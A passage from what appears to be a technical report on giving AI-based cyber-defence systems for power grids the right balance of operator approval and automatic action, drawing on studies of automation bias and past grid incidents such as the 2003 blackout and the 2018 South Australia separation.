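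Normal operation provides plenty of data on false alarms. If a detector raises none in *n* independent windows, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate below 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 windows, or 27 hours, without a false alarm, but data from a single day leaves out storms, holidays and most maintenance. The pair of independent detectors needs a joint false-alarm rate of one in a million, which takes 3 million windows, or about three years, without a joint false alarm to confirm.

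The detection rate is harder to check because there are so few real attacks. Engineers can stage attacks, but the detector may do better on those than on attacks nobody thought to stage.

None of the five 2026 studies measured its rates on a working grid. Three used simulated grids, one used laboratory traffic and one used benchmark datasets. The field evidence for automatic action mainly concerns simpler triggers, such as the canary files at the large Polish plant. *F* should be tiny for these decoys, so an alarm can be strong evidence even when attacks are rare. One successful block doesn't establish *F*, but a utility can count how often its own decoys raise false alarms.

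## How advice to an operator fails

Advice and approval modes fail when the operator doesn't stop a real attack or approves a wrongful action. In the rule for acting or asking, the probabilities of these failures are *q* and *e*. A utility can lower both, but only if it knows where its own arrangement fails between the detector and the operator's answer.

### An alarm system that stopped without warning

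When no alerts arrive, an operator can't tell from that alone whether the grid is fine or the alarm system is broken. Operators in Ohio faced this problem on 14 August 2003, before the North American blackout that the trade site AZoM calls the largest in US history. At 14:14, a software fault stopped the alarms at FirstEnergy, a utility there. According to the joint US-Canadian investigation, the operators didn't know about the fault and took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

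Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped. Other grid organisations phoned about the trouble, but the operators at first discounted the calls because the reports didn't match their screens. FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted the failed server without asking the operators whether the alarms were working again. Soon after 16:05 the failures spread beyond Ohio, and about 50 million people lost power.

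FirstEnergy's alarms failed without an attack, but an attacker who reached the alarm server could also stop them. A utility can detect this failure by sending a test alert every minute and having a separate device sound a buzzer if one doesn't arrive. The test alert has to reach the operator's screen, because a server can otherwise run normally while delivering no alarms.

### Alerts that nobody picks out

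Alerts also get lost among other information. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes how operators at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, have to piece together large amounts of data from scattered tools. A detector with its own screen gives operators another tool to check.

The operator may also be the wrong person to judge whether an attack is under way. *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid* reports interviews with control-room dispatchers who had no time to look for signs of a cyberattack when they first responded to an incident. Detecting an attack took people in several roles, at both local and regional levels. A utility should therefore send each alert to a security analyst as well as the operator, and record who opened it and when.

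Attackers can overload operators on purpose. *RADAMS* (2021) describes feints that set off so many alerts that operators fail to inspect the one from the real attack. Its proposed defence makes some categories of alert less noticeable. This saves operators' attention, but an attacker who learns which categories the system plays down can hide an attack in them. It is safer to group related alerts, so that 40 alerts from one maintenance job appear as a single incident. Signs of overload include rising response times and operators closing alerts in batches without opening them.

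### Reliance that tracks reliability

An operator can read an alert and still make the wrong decision. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a long-standing distinction between misuse, relying on automation when it is unreliable, and disuse, ignoring it when it is reliable. Operators with appropriate trust avoid both because they rely on the system more in situations where it is more often right.

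Appropriate trust is different from approving recommendations as often as the system is right. Suppose that 90% of a system's recommendations are right and the operator approves 90% of them, but without being able to tell good from bad. The operator then makes the right decision in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases, which is worse than the 90% from approving everything. The operator adds something only by approving right recommendations more often than wrong ones.

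Which error is more likely depends on how accurate the system has been. The single detector in the previous section raised nearly 1,000 false alarms for each attack, so an operator who dismissed every alert would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss the attack. When a system is almost always right, operators are tempted to approve its advice out of habit. A better detector can therefore replace disuse with misuse, so the utility should test its operators again after a major upgrade.

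It also helps to teach operators when the detector tends to be wrong, for instance during software updates or emergency repairs. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which people who understood an AI system's strengths and weaknesses performed better with it, even though the system's accuracy stayed the same.

### Doubting a tool that sometimes helped

In the replica control-room trial described earlier, Wenskovitch and colleagues also asked the only participant to rate trust on a scale from 1 to 5. In five of the seven scenarios, average trust in the AI recommender was between 1.73 and 2.29, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the written procedures.

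Some of this distrust was justified. The researchers scored each solution by how much the participant had to change the grid, so lower scores were better. The final score was worse with the tool in four scenarios and better in three, one of them only slightly.

In one scenario, however, the tool seems to have helped a lot. After the loss of a transformer, the participant scored 369 without the tool, 182 with it, and 285 in a later repeat without it (lower is better), so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. The participant still trusted the tool less than the procedures. Trust ratings settled after the early trials, so if a utility introduces a detector before tuning it, operators may keep their first impression.

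A follow-up, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), compared scores for one kind of change to the grid. A person with the tool did at least as well as a person without it in 57% of scenarios, and better than the tool alone in 83%. These percentages match four out of seven and five out of six, so they may rest on very few trials. The second figure is still a reason to let operators modify a recommendation instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

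Both studies dealt with equipment failures, not attacks. In a working control room, the clearest sign of disuse is a record of rejected recommendations that later proved right. Another sign is that operators repeat the whole analysis before responding to each recommendation, which means the advice saves them no time.

### Approving advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, someone follows incorrect advice, such as a recommendation to block the backup control centre. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as FirstEnergy's operators did.

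The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen that lets an operator accept advice with one button but requires a form to reject it would encourage the same mistake.

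Labelling data is very different from running a grid, though. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and knew little about it. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and among the studies that did find bias, it was much weaker under those conditions. Expertise doesn't always prevent the bias, however. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a study in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match wrong AI suggestions.

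Grid operators are experts on overloaded lines but usually not on firewall rules. If the pattern in the survey holds for them, they should be better at catching a bad recommendation to open a breaker than one to block a computer. A security analyst would have the opposite problem. If a countermeasure affects both the computer network and the grid, the utility may need approval from both the operator and the analyst, if there is time.

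Operators have to approve or reject a recommendation under time pressure, which makes them less likely to check it. Warning signs that they aren't checking are an approval rate close to 100% and responses too quick for anyone to have opened the evidence.

### GridOptions and the eight operators at TenneT

GridOptions at TenneT is one of the first AI advice tools in a real grid control room. It recommends ways to reconfigure substations so that lines don't overload in the next 24 hours. It shows the advantages and disadvantages of several plans, and the operator chooses one and carries it out. The developers intend this design to reduce both misuse and disuse.

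*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation with all eight senior operators who used the tool. All eight completed the 11 steps of a guided exercise, although four needed some help or asked questions. Their trust scores averaged 69 out of 100. Three of them then worked on broader tasks and gave the tool 92 out of 100 for usability and the lowest possible score for workload. The researchers had picked two of these three because they had done so well in the exercise.

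These are good results for a planning tool, and the eight people in the study are all of its users. But no task included a poor recommendation, so the study can't show whether the operators would have noticed one. The near-zero workload also suggests that the tasks were much calmer than an attack would be. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing both conditions next.

In the test, the operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open a drawing of the substation and see the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping it saves time when the recommendation is sound, but the drawing might be the operator's last chance to notice a wrong switching action.

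### Too little knowledge, and less practice

An operator who doesn't understand the evidence can't give meaningful approval. In the example of the contractor's workstation, the operator would have to know whether a series of commands is normal for that controller, and may have only a few minutes to find out. This failure is evident when different operators give different answers to the same case, or when they always do what the security colleague on the phone suggests. More time wouldn't help much unless the operator could use it to get better evidence.

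Good advice can also make people less able to work without it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who used generative AI did better while practising, but scored 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. That figure doesn't carry over to a control room, because experienced operators have years of practice and students are still learning. But operators may also lose skill if they are always given a remedy, because they get less practice at finding one.

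Loss of skill is hard to notice while the software works. An attack may disable the software, and then the operator needs those skills most, as in Ukraine in 2015. A utility should therefore hold some drills without the advice system every year and compare the results over time.

The tool can also help operators stay in practice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) suggests, as a future improvement, that GridOptions let operators enter their own plan and compare it with the recommended ones. This suits planning hours ahead better than responding to an attack that leaves two minutes.

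### When the attacker controls the screen

An operator may distrust a correct warning because the attacker has made everything else look normal. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes how Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged industrial equipment, replayed normal data to the operators' displays. An operator who checks a warning against such a display will conclude that the warning is false. If the attacker also falsifies the detector's inputs, the operator may approve a harmful recommendation because the display seems to confirm it.

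Adams (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, observed two licensed nuclear operators, with 60 years of experience between them, in a full-scale simulator. Over three days they worked through ten scenarios, some of which included falsified displays. The operators kept the plant safe, though its automatic systems sometimes intervened before they did. Adams found that the operators succeeded by following procedures and relying on the plant's safety systems, not by working out what was wrong.

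Protective relays that work independently of the screens could help a grid operator in the same way. That protection would be weaker if the attacker also disabled the relays, as attackers tried to do near Kyiv in 2016. False displays could also lead an operator to follow the wrong procedure, a problem Adams planned to study next.

Air traffic controllers did much worse when they had to identify the attacks themselves. Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, tested eight experienced Swedish controllers in two 25-minute simulations after a practice run. The attacks included false altitudes, duplicate aircraft and aircraft that ignored instructions. Controllers gained up to 100 points for a correct identification and lost up to 100 for a missed attack or a wrong guess. The researchers weighted the points by difficulty and divided the total by the number of attacks.

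Every controller had a negative score in both runs. The average was −391 in the first run and −199 in the second, which they did after watching a training video. If the scoring worked as described, averages this low imply several errors for each real attack, so the controllers must have made many wrong guesses. Yet they rated their awareness of the situation at more than 4 out of 6 in both runs, so a utility shouldn't rely on operators' own impressions of how well they would cope.

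Seven of the eight improved, but the study had no comparison group, so the effect of the video can't be separated from the effect of practice. The simulator also used an unfamiliar airport and typed commands instead of radio. One controller pointed out that the equipment at work would help to distinguish a pilot's error from an attack. The results therefore apply more to people without an independent source of information than to those in a well-equipped control room.

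Warnings can help people who are under attack. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) cites research in which pilots monitored less well during an attack on navigation systems, and warnings partly made up for this. innovations-report's *New system trains good grid operators with bad data* describes a programme at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that trains grid operators with false data in a replica control room. In real operation, the main sign of falsification is that the display disagrees with a measurement that reaches the operator by another route.

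### What a usable recommendation shows

A recommendation should include enough information for the operator to judge it without searching through other screens. The table uses invented details to show what the alert about the contractor's workstation could contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Workstation 14 has sent six settings changes to the controller at North substation since 3:10. There is no work order. |
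| Uncertainty | Of the last 40 alerts like this one, 39 were maintenance and one is unexplained. |
| Consequence of acting | The contractor loses access. The operator can still see and control the substation. |
| Consequence of waiting | The workstation could disable a relay within about five minutes. |
| Rollback | Remove the block from the control room. This took one minute in the last test. |
| Independent check | Call the contractor on the number in the printed list, and compare the substation's readings with those from the other end of the line. |

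The operator should see substation names, not the internal numbers that slowed the participant in the replica control room. The record of past alerts is more useful than the score of 0.93 alone. GridOptions doesn't yet show how uncertain its recommendations are. Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider uncertainty estimates necessary for adequate trust, and propose an alert whenever the tool recommends something it has never recommended before.

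*Towards a Comprehensive Framework for Cyber-Incident Response Decision Support in Smart Grids* (Sen, Aust and colleagues, 2024) presents a system designed specifically for attacks on energy grids. The system matches security alerts to a known sequence of attack steps. For each step, it looks up possible countermeasures in the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK and ranks them by six criteria: cost, time to put in place, duration, area affected, technical impact, and whether someone has to be on site. The utility sets the weight of each criterion. The operator then sees a diagram of the attack with the highest-ranked countermeasure at each step.

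The diagram puts the evidence and the proposed response in one place, and several criteria correspond to columns in the inventory of countermeasures. But the ranking leaves out the harm of waiting, the rollback and any independent check. Because the diagram shows only the top countermeasure for each step, the operator can't see whether the second-ranked one was nearly as good and much easier to undo.

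Sen and colleagues simulated 1,000 scenarios for each of three criteria with randomly chosen weights. When a criterion such as cost got more weight, the system generally chose countermeasures that did better on it. This confirms that the ranking responds to the weights as it should, but it doesn't show that the recommendations are good or that operators make better decisions with them.

The amount of detail in the advice should depend on how much time the operator has. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos observed operators explaining their reasoning aloud in two sessions at TenneT. For day-ahead planning, the researchers propose that the operator and the tool explore several scenarios together. For an unexpected outage, the operator would limit the search to the affected region and quickly settle on a single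 plan.

Their design assumes that uncertainty falls as an event gets closer, which makes sense for overloads caused by the weather. In an attack, the operator may have little time and still not know which readings are true. The utility should therefore work out beforehand what each countermeasure would do and how to reverse it, so that the alert only has to add the current evidence.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

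Explanations don't reliably make people better at spotting wrong advice. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A chart of the network features that raised the detector's score might look convincing but give the operator nothing to check. "No work order exists for this workstation" is a better explanation because the operator can confirm or refute it with one phone call.

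*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. An operator could first look at the evidence, choose "attack", "maintenance" or "unclear", and only then see the recommendation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue for similar friction, including defeaters (reasons to doubt a conclusion).

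Friction takes time, so it can raise *q* while lowering *e*. Friction makes sense for a slow attack or a countermeasure that is hard to undo, such as islanding, but it could be harmful when the operator has two minutes to respond. In either case, rejecting the recommendation should take no more effort than approving it.

### Measuring whether oversight works

A log of approvals doesn't show that operators checked the recommendations before approving them. To find out, the utility can plant wrong recommendations in simulator drills and count how many the operators reject. It has to mix in correct ones, or an operator who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The drills then give estimates of *e*, the share of wrong recommendations that operators approve, and *q*, the share of correct ones that they reject or answer too late.

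A few successful drills are weak evidence that *e* is low. If operators correctly reject all of ten planted recommendations, *e* could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To support the one in ten assumed in the previous section, they would have to reject all of about 30. Eight operators could cover that many with four cases each, but the pooled result could hide one person who approves nearly everything.

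The test cases should resemble the failures that the utility worries about. Some should include falsified displays, and some should come at night or among many other alarms. Others should include an attack that triggers no alert, to test for errors of omission. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, describes a test plan from the AI4REALNET project with 12 scenarios and 62 indicators. The plan includes programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures, and protocols for measuring trust and workload.

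A comparison group shows whether the advice helps. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups of 23 with different levels of support, and only one group had AI advice. A utility has too few operators for groups of that size, but each operator can handle some cases with the system and some without it, in random order. If the system doesn't help them catch more attacks or catch them sooner, approval mode adds a step without adding protection.

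## How automatic action fails, and how an attacker can provoke it

Automatic mode avoids the mistakes an operator can make when approving a countermeasure, but it removes the person who might notice that something is wrong. In veto mode, the operator can still cancel a mistaken countermeasure, but the grid can change during the delay. If the system announces that it will open a line in 60 seconds, a fault may take out the neighbouring line before then. The system should therefore check conditions again just before it acts.

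Most of the evidence on these failures comes from conventional automation, which has switched grid equipment for decades.

| Failure | Early sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Action on a false alarm | Similar alarms during maintenance or after software changes | Confirm with an independent measurement |
| Right action at the wrong place | The address in the alarm matches two devices in the inventory, or none | Check the target against a second record before acting |
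| Action based on an outdated grid model | Calculated power flows drift away from measured ones | Refuse to act when the model is too old or doesn't fit |
| Repeated switching | The same equipment switches twice within minutes | Limit repeats, then leave the decision to the operator |
| Conflict with relays or another company's automation | One system reverses what another has just done | Test the systems together and agree which acts first |
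| One software fault everywhere | The same error on several devices after an update | Update a few devices at a time |
| Action that an attacker provokes | Alarms concentrate on equipment the grid can't spare | Cap the total effect of all automatic actions |

### How a distant lightning strike cut off South Australia

On 25 August 2018, a remedial action scheme separated South Australia from Victoria because of a lightning strike more than a thousand kilometres away. According to *Queensland and South Australia system separation on 25 August 2018* (2019), the official report by AEMO, eastern Australia's grid operator, the lightning hit a tower that carried both circuits of the link between Queensland and New South Wales. Two seconds later Queensland, which had been exporting 870 MW, was disconnected from the other states, and they were short of power.

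The scheme, at Heywood in Victoria, is meant to act when Heywood loses its connection to the rest of Victoria, so that a large aluminium smelter doesn't stay connected to an isolated South Australia. It infers this from three simultaneous measurements:

- the power arriving from the rest of Victoria suddenly falls by more than 280 MW
- the power arriving from South Australia suddenly rises by more than 200 MW
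- the frequency is below 49.7 Hz.

The connection was intact that day. But South Australian generators had reacted to the falling frequency by sending more power to Victoria, as the grid needed, and the increased flow helped to meet all three conditions. The scheme cut South Australia off 5.6 seconds after Queensland separated. Victoria and New South Wales lost the power South Australia had been exporting, their frequency fell below 49 Hz, and low-frequency relays disconnected 997 MW of demand, 904 MW of it at smelters. Everyone had power again by 15:28.

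It isn't clear how much of the 997 MW the scheme caused, because the states had already lost Queensland's 870 MW. AEMO puts more of the blame on power stations that no longer respond to frequency changes, and points out that in 2008 the grid lost 1,091 MW from Queensland without disconnecting anyone.

The scheme did what its designers had specified, so testing it against the specification would not have revealed the problem. An AI system can fail in the same way if nobody thought to include a distant disturbance in its training data. Breaker positions would probably have shown that the Victorian lines were still connected, but the scheme would have had to wait for those signals.

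### Commands for a grid that had already split

For several minutes after the separation, AEMO's control systems operated as if Queensland and South Australia were still connected to the rest of the grid. Both regions had too much power, but the central system kept signalling generators there to raise their output. The program that schedules generation also kept planning exports over the disconnected links. Staff had to reconfigure both systems by hand, which can take up to 15 minutes. They gave South Australia its own control area after about seven minutes and Queensland after about eight.

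An AI system with the same outdated picture of the grid might disconnect customers in an area that has surplus power. This is more likely during an attack, because the attacker may open breakers and falsify the data that would show they are open. The system can make a simple check by comparing frequencies, which are nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid. In this case, frequency rose to 50.9 Hz in Queensland and fell below 49 Hz in Victoria. If the frequencies in two areas remain different, the system should stop any power action that assumes the areas are connected.

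### A healthy line that looked faulty

In August 2017, one wrong signal at a North American utility set off a protection system and disabled a remedial action scheme. NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse* (2018) describes how a technician preparing a 500 kV line for a switch replacement wanted the relays to treat the switch as closed. The technician assumed the wrong starting position, so the relays received the signal for "open". The line went back into service in the early hours. Around midday, as power flow rose, the protection system treated the current near the apparently open switch as a fault and tripped the healthy line.

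The remedial action scheme should then have disconnected a second line. It didn't, because the wrong signal had also turned off its detection of the first line's loss. The control room had no alarm to show that this detection was off. The second line tripped 58 seconds later because of high voltage. A large part of the utility's grid separated, and customers lost power.

Breaker and switch positions are therefore not enough alone either. A system should compare them with the power flow at both ends of the line and alert someone if they disagree. NERC also suggests an alarm for when part of a scheme stops working, which in this case would have given staff most of the morning to find the mistake. AI systems need the same alarm, since an attacker may try to disable part of the defence without anyone noticing.

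### Repeated switching and the customers' own automation

After a fault, utilities often reclose a breaker automatically to see whether the fault has gone. On 10 July 2024, this routine contributed to the sudden loss of about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in the area of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. Some data centres have controls that switch to backup power after a certain number of disturbances. According to NS Energy, about 1,260 MW dropped off at the third voltage dip, which coincided with the third attempt to close the breaker, and stayed off for hours.

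Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, thinks data centres are too sensitive to voltage. Power Magazine instead blames two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated, which fits the July 2024 event better because most of the demand stayed connected through the first two dips. Under either explanation, the relays had worked normally. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns that large losses of this kind can follow faults that protection clears as it should. PJM had another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and has since had a larger one.

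An AI system that opens, restores and reopens a line could cause a similar series of dips. A limit on repeats should count all switching that affects a customer, including switching by relays, because the customer's controls would react the same way whether one system or three caused the dips.

US rules require planners to check each remedial action scheme at least once every five years for harmful interactions with other schemes and protection systems, according to FERC, the federal energy regulator. Five years is too long between checks when a supplier can change software overnight and an owner can change the controls at a data centre without telling the utility.

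### RAND's simulations of companies with AI

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated what happens to a grid as more companies adopt AI. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND is about everyday decisions on how much power to generate or use, not about cyber defence. Some companies in the model generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. They take turns, and each chooses an action *a* with probability

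Pr(*a*) = exp[*Tu*(*a*)] / Σ exp[*Tu*(*a*′)],

where *u* is the company's payoff, including a penalty if total supply and demand don't match, and the sum covers all the actions it can consider. The higher *T* is, the more strongly the company favours the best action, but it sometimes chooses a bad one. Companies with AI can consider every possible level of output or demand, while the others consider only levels close to their current one.

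Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each number of AI companies. With one or three companies of each type, the total payoff rose towards its best value, near zero. With six or more of each type, a growing number of runs fell towards a stable but much worse result of about −4.5 million. A company with a wide range of choices can make a very large mistake, and the next companies may be unable to compensate for it. Giving AI companies faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best action didn't cause this decline.

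When the AI companies could take only small steps, the system became stable again, but at a value of about −970,000. With one AI company of each type and no such limit, the average final value was about −15,000. The limit prevented the worst outcome but greatly reduced performance.

The simulations are weak evidence about real AI systems. They used one algorithm, and Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. Runs also ended in the poor result when every company had a wide choice and none was labelled as using AI, so the range of choices seems to matter more than AI itself. RAND's summary for general readers adds that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the AI users' moves, but the model doesn't represent understanding. The simulations do support limiting how far any one system can move the grid before others have had time to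 respond.

### One faulty update on 8.5 million computers

Software on many devices can fail at once if they all receive the same faulty update. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that crashed Windows computers around the world, even though there was no attack. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the outage affected 8.5 million devices.

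CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to new rules that used 21 inputs when the program on each computer supplied only 20. The program crashed when it tried to read the 21st. The program that checked the rules was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved them. Earlier tests missed the problem because they accepted any value for the last input and so never read it. The faulty rules were separate from the product's AI models.

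Idaho National Laboratory's *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* found that no electric utility suffered physical effects and few had IT problems. But grid software can fail in the same way. Tripwire, a security company, recounts a case from a NERC report in which staff installed an untested update in both control centres at the same time. The update produced an alarm text longer than the program allowed, which stopped a critical task and disrupted automatic control of generation.

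CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of computers first, watches for crashes and jumps in false alarms, and then moves on to larger groups. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. A utility should therefore never update its main and backup control centres at the same time. With staged updates, some computers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

### How an attacker can turn the defence against the grid

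An attacker who can't open a breaker may still be able to produce the signs that make a defensive system open it. For example, the attacker could send false measurements suggesting that a substation is in danger, or make suspicious traffic seem to come from a computer the control room needs. Even when the detector correctly detects an attack, the countermeasure may hit the wrong target and do the damage the attacker wanted.

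In *Cyber Attacks on Power System Automation and Protection and Impact Analysis*, Subramaniam Rajkumar, Tealane and colleagues (2020) tested commercial relays connected to a simulated grid, assuming that the attacker already had access to the substation's network. False data could make the relays trip without a fault or keep them from reacting to a real one, and the resulting disconnections could spread across the simulated grid. These were ordinary relays, so the problem doesn't depend on AI.

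AI can make automatic action easier to provoke if the AI reacts to signs that are easier to fake. To set off low-frequency relays across a whole region, an attacker has to create a real shortage of power or falsify data at many substations, whereas suspicious network traffic is very easy to produce. Before a utility allows an automatic countermeasure, it should therefore compare the harm an attacker could do by provoking it with the harm the same attacker could do directly. If suspicious traffic can trigger a breaker to open, an attacker who can only send network traffic gains the ability to open it.

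Predictable responses increase the risk. An attacker who knows what triggers a countermeasure and which equipment it affects can wait to trigger it until that equipment is most needed, such as during a heatwave or when a parallel line is out for repair. If the utility uses a standard product, the attacker may be able to buy a copy and practise on it. They can also provoke a mild response first to learn how the system behaves.

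Detection should be hard for an attacker to predict, for instance through moving decoys and secret thresholds. The automatic responses should be few, well tested and predictable, because operators and neighbouring grids need to know what to expect when power is switched. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) lists a related grid defence called a moving target, which means changing parts of a system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

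Provoked alarms also undermine the calculation of how sure the detector must be. The pair of independent detectors described earlier was right 48% of the time, with about one joint false alarm a year. If an attacker provokes ten more joint alarms, the figure becomes

0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.9855 + 10) ≈ 8%.

That is below the 13% threshold for automatic action against the fast attack, so the attacker can push the detectors below the threshold in a single night. The system should therefore be less likely to take drastic countermeasures after a sudden cluster of alarms.

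### What the safeguards cost

Each safeguard against wrongful action can also delay or prevent a countermeasure that the grid needs.

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Attacks it may let through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Milliseconds within a substation, seconds through SCADA | Those that falsify or disable the second source |
| Agreement between devices | Time to exchange messages | Those that too few devices detect |
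| Cap on disconnected load | None below the cap, then the operator's response time | Those that require more load shedding than the cap allows |
| Limit on repeated actions | None at first, then the operator's response time | Those that continue after the limit |
| Block based on a grid simulation | Seconds to minutes | Those for which the simulation wrongly rejects the remedy |

Whether a delay matters depends on the device. Subramaniam Rajkumar and colleagues explain that a widely used standard for digital substations leaves out encryption because trip signals must arrive within 3–4 milliseconds. Even a brief check may be too slow for a relay, but a detector that needs 32 seconds of data can easily wait another second for confirmation.

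Requiring agreement between devices need not mean missing more attacks. If three devices each recognise an attack 95% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them recognise it with probability

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 99.3%.

By comparison, two devices that must agree recognise it only about 90% of the time. HARMONIE's relay voting used the same two-out-of-three principle, which offers less protection if one attack can disable several devices at once. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023) requires most remedial action schemes to be designed so that the grid still meets its performance requirements if one component fails. A utility that adds a confirming sensor should check that the grid would also meet them if that sensor failed.

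A cap on how much load the system may disconnect is one of the best protections against provoked load shedding, because it still works when the detector is wrong. With a 300 MW cap on the 30 GW grid from the earlier frequency example, a wrongful action would at first raise the frequency by about 0.06 Hz per second, which other controls can usually correct. But if the grid lost 1.8 GW, immediately shedding 300 MW would slow the fall only from 0.375 to about 0.31 Hz per second, and the frequency would reach 48.8 Hz after 3.8 seconds instead of 3.2. A system with a low cap therefore can't replace the low-frequency relays, which should remain separate from it.

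The cap has to cover the total across all sites, or an attacker could provoke many small disconnections that add up to a large one. Network measures need the same kind of cap, because an attacker could provoke the blocking of both of a substation's communication links, one after the other. A useful category for choosing the cap is the "limited impact" scheme in NERC's standard, which can't cause or contribute to cascading outages, uncontrolled separation or certain kinds of instability, whether it acts by mistake or fails to act.

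A limit on how often the system can repeat a countermeasure stops an attacker from triggering it indefinitely. But the attacker could use up the limit by faking signs of an attack before the real one begins. When the system reaches the limit, it should therefore alert the operator and switch to approval mode, and only a person should be able to reset the limit.

Simulating an action's effect on the grid before allowing it can block a dangerous action that looks sensible from one substation, but only if the simulation is right. On 13 November 2025, the utility PacifiCorp simulated the planned outage of a 500 kV line in Wyoming and saw no warning. When it opened the line, about 250,000 customers lost power, some for up to 9.5 hours.

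According to WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), PacifiCorp had effectively turned off a remedial action scheme by raising its threshold to keep it from tripping wind farms by accident during the switching. After the line opened, local voltage fell to 28% of normal in about a third of a second. Protective relays then correctly tripped 14 more lines, and part of Wyoming and South Dakota separated from the western grid. All of this took 0.62 seconds, so nobody could have prevented it by reclosing the breaker. Within six seconds, the grid had lost about 1,120 MW of demand and 4,853 MW of generation.

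PacifiCorp's simulation had predicted a voltage low enough to trigger an alarm, but nobody had enabled the alarm when the equipment entered service in 2020. The real voltage fell much further than predicted. In the model, 43% of the generators had missing or unenforced limits on how much reactive power they could supply, so they supported the voltage more than real machines could.

Two regional coordinators also ran simulations. One coordinator assumed that the remedial action scheme was still on and found no problem, which suggests that the scheme could have prevented the collapse. The other coordinator's simulation showed low voltages and sometimes reached no solution. Its staff doubted these results because about 64 similar failures in the previous two months had proved harmless.

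An automatic block would have had to handle those failures too. If it rejected every action for which the simulation found no solution, it could have stopped harmless actions in that area about once a day. If it let them through, it might have allowed the one that caused the blackout. Referring such cases to an operator would be safer when there is time.

Power actions that can't wait need approval in advance, as suggested earlier for load shedding. Before acting, the system only has to check that grid conditions still match those the engineers simulated, including the current settings of every remedial action scheme that affects the result.

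## Assigning each countermeasure its mode and its limits

Once a utility has worked through the inventory, the time test, the threshold and the likely failures, it has to use the results to write a permission for each countermeasure. The permission should state what the system may do by itself, to which equipment, under which conditions, and what happens if no operator responds.

CISA's *Low Regret Methodology for IOC Response* calls an automatic action low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, whether or not the information behind it is correct. In the act-or-ask rule, that means *W*, the harm of a wrongful action, is close to zero, so the system can act on weak evidence. Any action that may affect operations is high-regret. Most grid countermeasures fit that second definition, so a utility can't use the label alone to decide how to handle them.

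### Idaho's response matrix and the least disruptive step

*Software Defined Cyber-Physical Testbed for Analysis of Automated Cyber Responses* (Vaagensmith, Rieger and colleagues, 2019) describes a response matrix proposed at Idaho National Laboratory. Engineers list the possible network responses before any attack. During an attack, a program gives each response a confidence score, with higher scores for responses that are less likely to break something the power system needs. The program applies the highest-scoring response, even if another is more likely to stop the attack. If the trouble continues, it tries the next one, and it alerts a person if none works.

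Vaagensmith and colleagues tested automatic responses on a simulated 13-bus microgrid. An attacker kept opening and closing a breaker, and flooded the operator's display with traffic so that the display couldn't send a command to close the breaker. The program disabled three network links one at a time, restoring each one if the attack continued. The microgrid recovered 7.7 seconds after the attack began. The detector had a rule written for this attack, so the test measured the response and not the detection. They left the full matrix for later work, so nobody knows yet whether the scores would rank responses correctly.

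In another test, the attacker sent a single false command to open the same breaker. The program did not intervene because the control software could close the breaker by itself. While the breaker was open, a bus upstream also lost voltage, although the team had expected it to keep its supply. A useful matrix has to record such side effects, which engineers may find only by simulation.

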